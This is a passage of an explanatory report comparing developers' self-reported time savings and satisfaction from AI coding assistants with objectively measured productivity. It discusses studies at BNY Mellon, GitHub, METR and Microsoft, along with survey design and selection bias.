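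Estimates of hours saved can also change faster than the tools plausibly do. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a yearly survey by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26%. Only 28% noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI. The tools improved over that year, so the real saving is unlikely to have fallen that much. Atlassian may have surveyed different people. Developers may also have started comparing their work with last year's, when they already had AI, instead of with work done by hand.

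### Satisfaction and time at BNY Mellon

Chen and colleagues asked engineers at the bank about both satisfaction and time saved, so they could compare each person's two answers. They received 2,989 responses, from a majority of the engineers with access to Copilot. Of these respondents, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week, which is less than 2.5% of a 40-hour week.

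The correlation between reported time saved and satisfaction was 0.34, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in time saved therefore account for only about 12% of the differences in satisfaction (0.34² ≈ 0.12). Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied although they reported saving only about half an hour a week. More than 100 reported saving over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied.

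The true relationship may be somewhat stronger than 0.34, because the highest answer available was "2+ hours", which groups someone who saves two hours with someone who saves ten. Even so, satisfaction is clearly a poor substitute for an estimate of time saved, and a worse one for a measurement of it.

Some engineers explained in their comments why the savings were small. One said that when Copilot's answer was wrong, asking for a correction produced the same wrong answer again. Another found it weaker in C#.

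The researchers also interviewed 11 people, three of them managers. One developer sometimes had to ask the same question four or five times. Others worried that junior colleagues copied code they did not understand, which left more work for reviewers. One manager estimated that reading code takes 70% to 80% of the time developers spend improving an existing program, and writing it only 10% to 20%. If so, a tool that halved the writing time and did nothing else would save 5% to 10% of the total.

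### Perceived and objective results across studies

A broader review by Wittig and colleagues covers 45 papers, which together use 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. Even "completion time" can mean measured seconds, an estimated percentage, agreement with a statement or a remark in an interview.

The measures differ so much that the researchers did not try to calculate an average effect. Instead, they recorded whether each result in the 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity was positive, neutral, negative or mixed. The table divides the 167 results into those based on people's perceptions and those measured objectively.

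| Direction of result | Perceived | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 64 (71.1%) | 42 (54.5%) |
| Neutral or no effect | 15 (16.7%) | 23 (29.9%) |
| Negative | 6 (6.7%) | 11 (14.3%) |
| Mixed | 5 (5.6%) | 1 (1.3%) |

These figures count findings regardless of effect size, so a saving of 2% and a saving of 50% each count as one positive result. The 71.1% is not the share of developers who reported a benefit.

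The overall difference between the two columns is statistically significant (p < 0.05), but Wittig and colleagues call the test exploratory because several results can come from the same paper. If all the results were independent, the gap of 16.6 percentage points in positive findings would have a 95% interval of about 2 to 31 points, so the real uncertainty is greater than that. The gap in negative findings, 6 results against 11, could easily be due to chance when taken alone.

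Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers classified the results. They judged statistically tested results by significance, so a real but modest saving in a small experiment could count as neutral. For survey percentages, they used the most common answer, so a tool could count as positive even if many people saw no benefit. Of all the statistically tested results, 53.9% were positive, compared with 81.5% of the results that the original papers described only as a general tendency.

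The pattern suggests that studies look more favourable when they rely on opinions or loose descriptions. It does not show that most developers are wrong about their own work, because the perceived and objective results often come from different people, tools and tasks, and more than half of the objective results were also positive.

Five of eight results on how people judged the tools themselves, mainly their accuracy, were negative. This fits the Stack Overflow surveys, in which many people who like AI also doubt its answers.

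### Less effort and less searching

Developers can rate a tool highly because it makes their work easier, even if it doesn't make it faster. Liang, Yang and Myers (2023) surveyed 410 developers, about half of whom used Python, in January 2023 for *Understanding the Usability of AI Programming Assistants*. Among regular users of AI assistants, 86% said autocompletion was an important reason for using them, 76% cited finishing tasks faster, and 68% cited not having to go online to recall syntax.

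Two of these three reasons concern typing and looking things up. Developers can do less of both and still take the same total time. In the 2021 experiment, for example, participants made fewer web searches with the plugin but showed no measurable time saving.

The engineers at Microsoft kept diaries, and many wrote about using AI instead of a web search. One, who was new to a JavaScript testing tool, built the first tests in a conversation with the assistant instead of digging through documentation. The engineer found this much quicker and less fragmented. The work could have felt less fragmented even if it was not quicker.

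Lower effort might also distort people's sense of time. An hour spent adjusting a draft may feel shorter than an hour of searches and dead ends. This is plausible, but none of these surveys tested it, because that would require measuring effort and time separately on the same tasks.

### Accepted suggestions and useful drafts

The survey by Ziegler and colleagues is the best evidence on what makes people feel productive with an autocomplete assistant. In February and March 2022, GitHub emailed 17,420 users of Copilot's free technical preview. The researchers matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage records.

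Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with 12 statements about speed, frustration, mental effort, searching, learning and the quality of their code. The researchers averaged the ratings into one score for perceived productivity and compared it with what each person had done with Copilot's suggestions.

| What the usage records show | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Share of displayed suggestions that the person accepted | 0.24 |
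| Accepted suggestions per hour | 0.21 |
| Characters of accepted code per hour | 0.16 |
| Share of accepted suggestions still mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 0.04 |
| Share of accepted suggestions completely unchanged after 10 minutes | 0.00 |

People who accepted a larger share of suggestions felt more productive, but people whose accepted suggestions lasted longer did not. Accepting a suggestion may feel like progress, while correcting it later may feel like ordinary programming. If developers credit Copilot with the progress but don't count the corrections against it, they will overestimate how much it helps.

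Ziegler and colleagues prefer another explanation, suggesting that a draft to tinker with can help more than a flawless but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. Bird and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the survey, make the same argument. In a diary entry from Microsoft that supports it, one engineer wrote that some suggestions had led down the wrong path but still prompted a different way of thinking about the problem.

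In a survey by Liang and colleagues, 86% of regular users said autocompletion was an important reason to use an assistant, while 50% said the same of finding possible solutions. Useful drafts probably explain some of developers' approval of these tools, but convenience mattered to more people.

The correlations don't show which explanation is right. Someone who is enthusiastic about AI may accept more suggestions and also give higher ratings, without either causing the other. The correlation of 0.24 is also weak, accounting for only about 6% of the differences in perceived productivity.

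Ziegler and colleagues warn against treating acceptance as a goal. If GitHub cut each suggestion in half and offered the halves one after the other, developers would accept more suggestions without getting more help.

### Guessing how long the work would have taken

To estimate how much time AI saved on a task, a developer has to know how long the task would have taken without it, which nobody observes. The developer may remember fairly well that a task took 60 minutes with AI, but AI saved 15 minutes if the task would otherwise have taken 75, and added 10 if it would have taken 50.

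When people don't know how much time a tool saved, they may rely on what they already believed. That would explain why METR's developers still estimated a saving close to their forecast, and why Copilot users in the 2022 JavaScript experiment gave the same average estimate as people who had only watched a video about Copilot.

The same problem occurs outside programming. Lobentanzer describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI to draft their notes from consultations. Of these, 86.5% thought they now spent less time on documentation, but they were no more likely than the others to have a measured saving. More use of the AI was associated with slightly less documentation time, about 30 seconds per scheduled hour for each ten-point rise in the share of visits where they used it. A saving of that size is probably too small to notice in a working day.

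An engineer at Microsoft wrote in a diary that suggestions from Copilot's chat had raised productivity by 50%. There was no comparable day's work to measure this against, so the figure is best read as an impression that the gain was large.

### Questions with no answer for "slower"

Some surveys give developers no way to report lost time. In a survey at BNY Mellon, engineers could answer that Copilot saved them no time, 1 to 30 minutes, 31 to 60 minutes, one to two hours, or more than two hours a week. An engineer who lost an hour repairing faulty code had to choose "No time savings".

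If five engineers each save an hour a week and five each lose an hour, the average effect is zero. But if a survey has no option for lost time, the five who lost an hour can only report saving nothing, so the survey shows an average saving of 30 minutes even when all ten answer as honestly as they can. The size of this error at BNY Mellon is unknown, because nobody asked how many engineers had lost time.

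All 12 statements in the GitHub survey were favourable to Copilot, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". Wittig and colleagues point out that disagreeing with such a statement may mean either that nothing changed or that things got worse. Bird and colleagues used a similar scale for overall experience, from "not at all positive" to "very positive". The scale in the 2021 plugin study had "very bad" at one end, which is one reason its lukewarm ratings are easier to interpret.

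Surveys would do better to ask first whether the work took more time, less time or about the same, and then how much. But the wording of questions cannot fully explain the positive reports, because METR's developers could say that AI had slowed them down, and on average they still reported that it saved them time.

### Who answers

People who like a tool may also be more willing to answer questions about it. Suppose that half of a tool's 1,000 users like it, and that 12% of those who like it answer a survey, compared with 6% of the rest. The survey then gets 60 favourable answers and 30 others, so 67% of respondents like the tool, compared with 50% of all users.

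The analysis by Ziegler and colleagues covers about 12% of the people GitHub invited, all of whom had chosen to join the preview and receive emails about it. Respondents accepted a slightly higher share of suggestions than Copilot users in general, which is direct evidence of some selection. Liang and colleagues invited people who had followed, copied or bookmarked projects connected with Copilot or Tabnine on GitHub, and only about 4% responded. However, 30% of the Copilot users who responded used it rarely or had given up on it, so not all respondents were fans.

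The large surveys have similar weaknesses. JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) weights its 24,534 responses to resemble developers in general, but warns that users of JetBrains products may still have been more likely to take part.

Stack Overflow's survey mainly reaches people who visit its site, so its results could even be biased against AI. In the 2026 survey, 64% said they were visiting the site less for simple questions. Developers who now take all their questions to an assistant are less likely to see the survey invitation, and they may be the keenest users of AI.

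Selection affects how well a percentage applies to other developers, but it cannot explain why the same developers' estimates and measured times disagreed in METR's trial.

### Do developers always overestimate?

The 2022 JavaScript experiment appears to be an exception, as Lobentanzer notes that Copilot users there underestimated their gain. They estimated that they were 35% more productive, which means about 26% less time (1 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.74), less than half of the measured saving.

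This underestimate is less certain than the overestimate in METR's study, though. The users' estimate of 26% falls within the wide interval for the JavaScript saving, so it could have been roughly right. METR's interval includes only slowdowns, so its developers' average estimate was almost certainly too high.

Put on the same scale, the two groups' estimates are strikingly close:

| Trial | Developers' estimate afterwards | Measured change in time |
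|---|---|---|
| JavaScript task, 2022 | −26% | −56% |
| METR, 2025 | −20% | +19% |

The measured effects are 75 percentage points apart, but developers' estimates differ by only six. One possible reason is that developers carry a general belief that AI gives a moderate boost, and report it regardless of how the task went. They would then overestimate AI's benefit when it is small and underestimate it when it is large. Two trials with different people, tools and questions cannot establish this, and some developers may have counted more than speed when they judged their productivity. But the results don't fit well with the simpler claim that developers always exaggerate.

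So no fixed correction will turn reported savings into real ones. Subtracting 40 points from every estimate because of METR's result would have produced a badly wrong estimate for the JavaScript task.

### What three weeks of use did to beliefs

Surveys usually find that people who use AI like it more than people who don't, which may only mean that those who liked the idea were the ones who tried it. Before their study at Microsoft began, Butler and colleagues found that 86% of engineers with regular Copilot experience thought AI coding tools were useful in their job, compared with 44% of the others. Yet only about 20% of each group trusted the code.

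The researchers randomly assigned engineers who were new to Copilot to use it for three weeks or go without it, to find out whether use itself changes opinions. They invited 10,000 engineers, 337 of whom completed the first survey. The final analysis includes 35 new users, 29 people who went without Copilot, and 42 existing users who kept using it. Most worked in C#, C++ or JavaScript, and few in Python.

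The table shows how far the new users agreed with three statements before and after, apparently on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I like using AI coding tools | 2.72 | 3.61 | < 0.0001 |
| AI coding tools are useful | 2.93 | 3.51 | 0.001 |
| AI coding tools generate correct code | 2.71 | 3.00 | 0.051 |

After three weeks, these engineers liked the tools much more and found them more useful, but their trust did not change significantly. This suggests that the high ratings in other surveys do not come only from enthusiasts who had made up their minds beforehand, and that approval does not require much trust. Satisfaction with AI correlated slightly more strongly with liking it and finding it useful (r = 0.69) than with trusting it (r = 0.61).

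The increase applies to people who used Copilot. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the engineers assigned to it, who reported never using it, and a quarter of the control group, who had tried AI tools. They also compared each group with its own earlier answers instead of directly comparing the changes in the two groups. This is a weaker test because opinions can shift for reasons unrelated to using Copilot. For example, engineers in both groups became more confident that they had unique technical skills.

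Butler and colleagues also compared the engineers' activity records from the three weeks with those from the six weeks before. None of the six measures changed significantly relative to the control group, including code changes (p = 0.5), pull requests (p = 0.9) and time spent in the code editor (p = 0.6).

This was weak evidence that Copilot had no effect. The paper reports statistical power of just 6% for code changes and 100% for pull requests, though the second figure is hard to reconcile with the researchers' suggestion that the groups were too small. Three weeks may also be too short to learn a new tool, and some engineers spent much of that time in meetings, on call or on holiday. Users reported using AI in only 56% of their diary entries.

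The study does show how quickly opinion can improve while any effect on output remains undetected. A company that only surveyed these engineers after three weeks would have judged the tool a success, even though their pull requests showed no detectable effect.

### What a stopwatch misses

Some of the benefits developers report are real but would not show up in a timed task, such as time saved for colleagues. An engineer at BNY Mellon described having to interrupt colleagues one by one for help before Copilot was available. If the engineer now gets that help from Copilot, colleagues are interrupted less, even if the engineer finishes no sooner. An experiment that times one person working alone cannot detect this.

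Another reason is that developers use the assistant for work that would otherwise not get done. A Microsoft engineer was astonished by how well the assistant wrote documentation and was happy to keep using it for that. If the alternative was no documentation at all, the assistant added time to the project but left it in a better state, and timing the work would capture only the added time.

Mental effort also matters in itself. Two developers may each spend an hour on a task, one on repetitive typing and the other on checking a draft and thinking about the design. If the second is less tired afterwards, the benefit may appear in the next task or not in any output at all, and only the developer can report it. Ziegler and colleagues also argue that surveys cover people's real work, whereas an experiment covers a few tasks that may not resemble it.

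In the JetBrains survey, 66% of developers did not believe, or were not sure, that current metrics reflect what they really contribute.

Developers' own reports are most trustworthy about what they can observe directly, such as frustration, tedium and whether they want to keep using a tool. That trust does not extend to their reports of hours saved, because they have to guess the figure.

Developers' unfavourable accounts matter too. Chen and colleagues identified six factors that matter for productivity with AI from their interviews at BNY Mellon. Only one was the speed and quality of finished tasks. The others were the ability to work without help, frustration and mental effort, ease of review, technical skill, and a sense of ownership of the code.

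Several interviewees feared that AI could damage the last two. One manager worried that new team members would accept code because it worked, without learning the technology behind it. A developer said that people who write most of a program themselves know where to look when it fails. Someone who let an assistant write it might finish sooner and be fully satisfied, then find months later, when the program breaks, that they don't know where to look.
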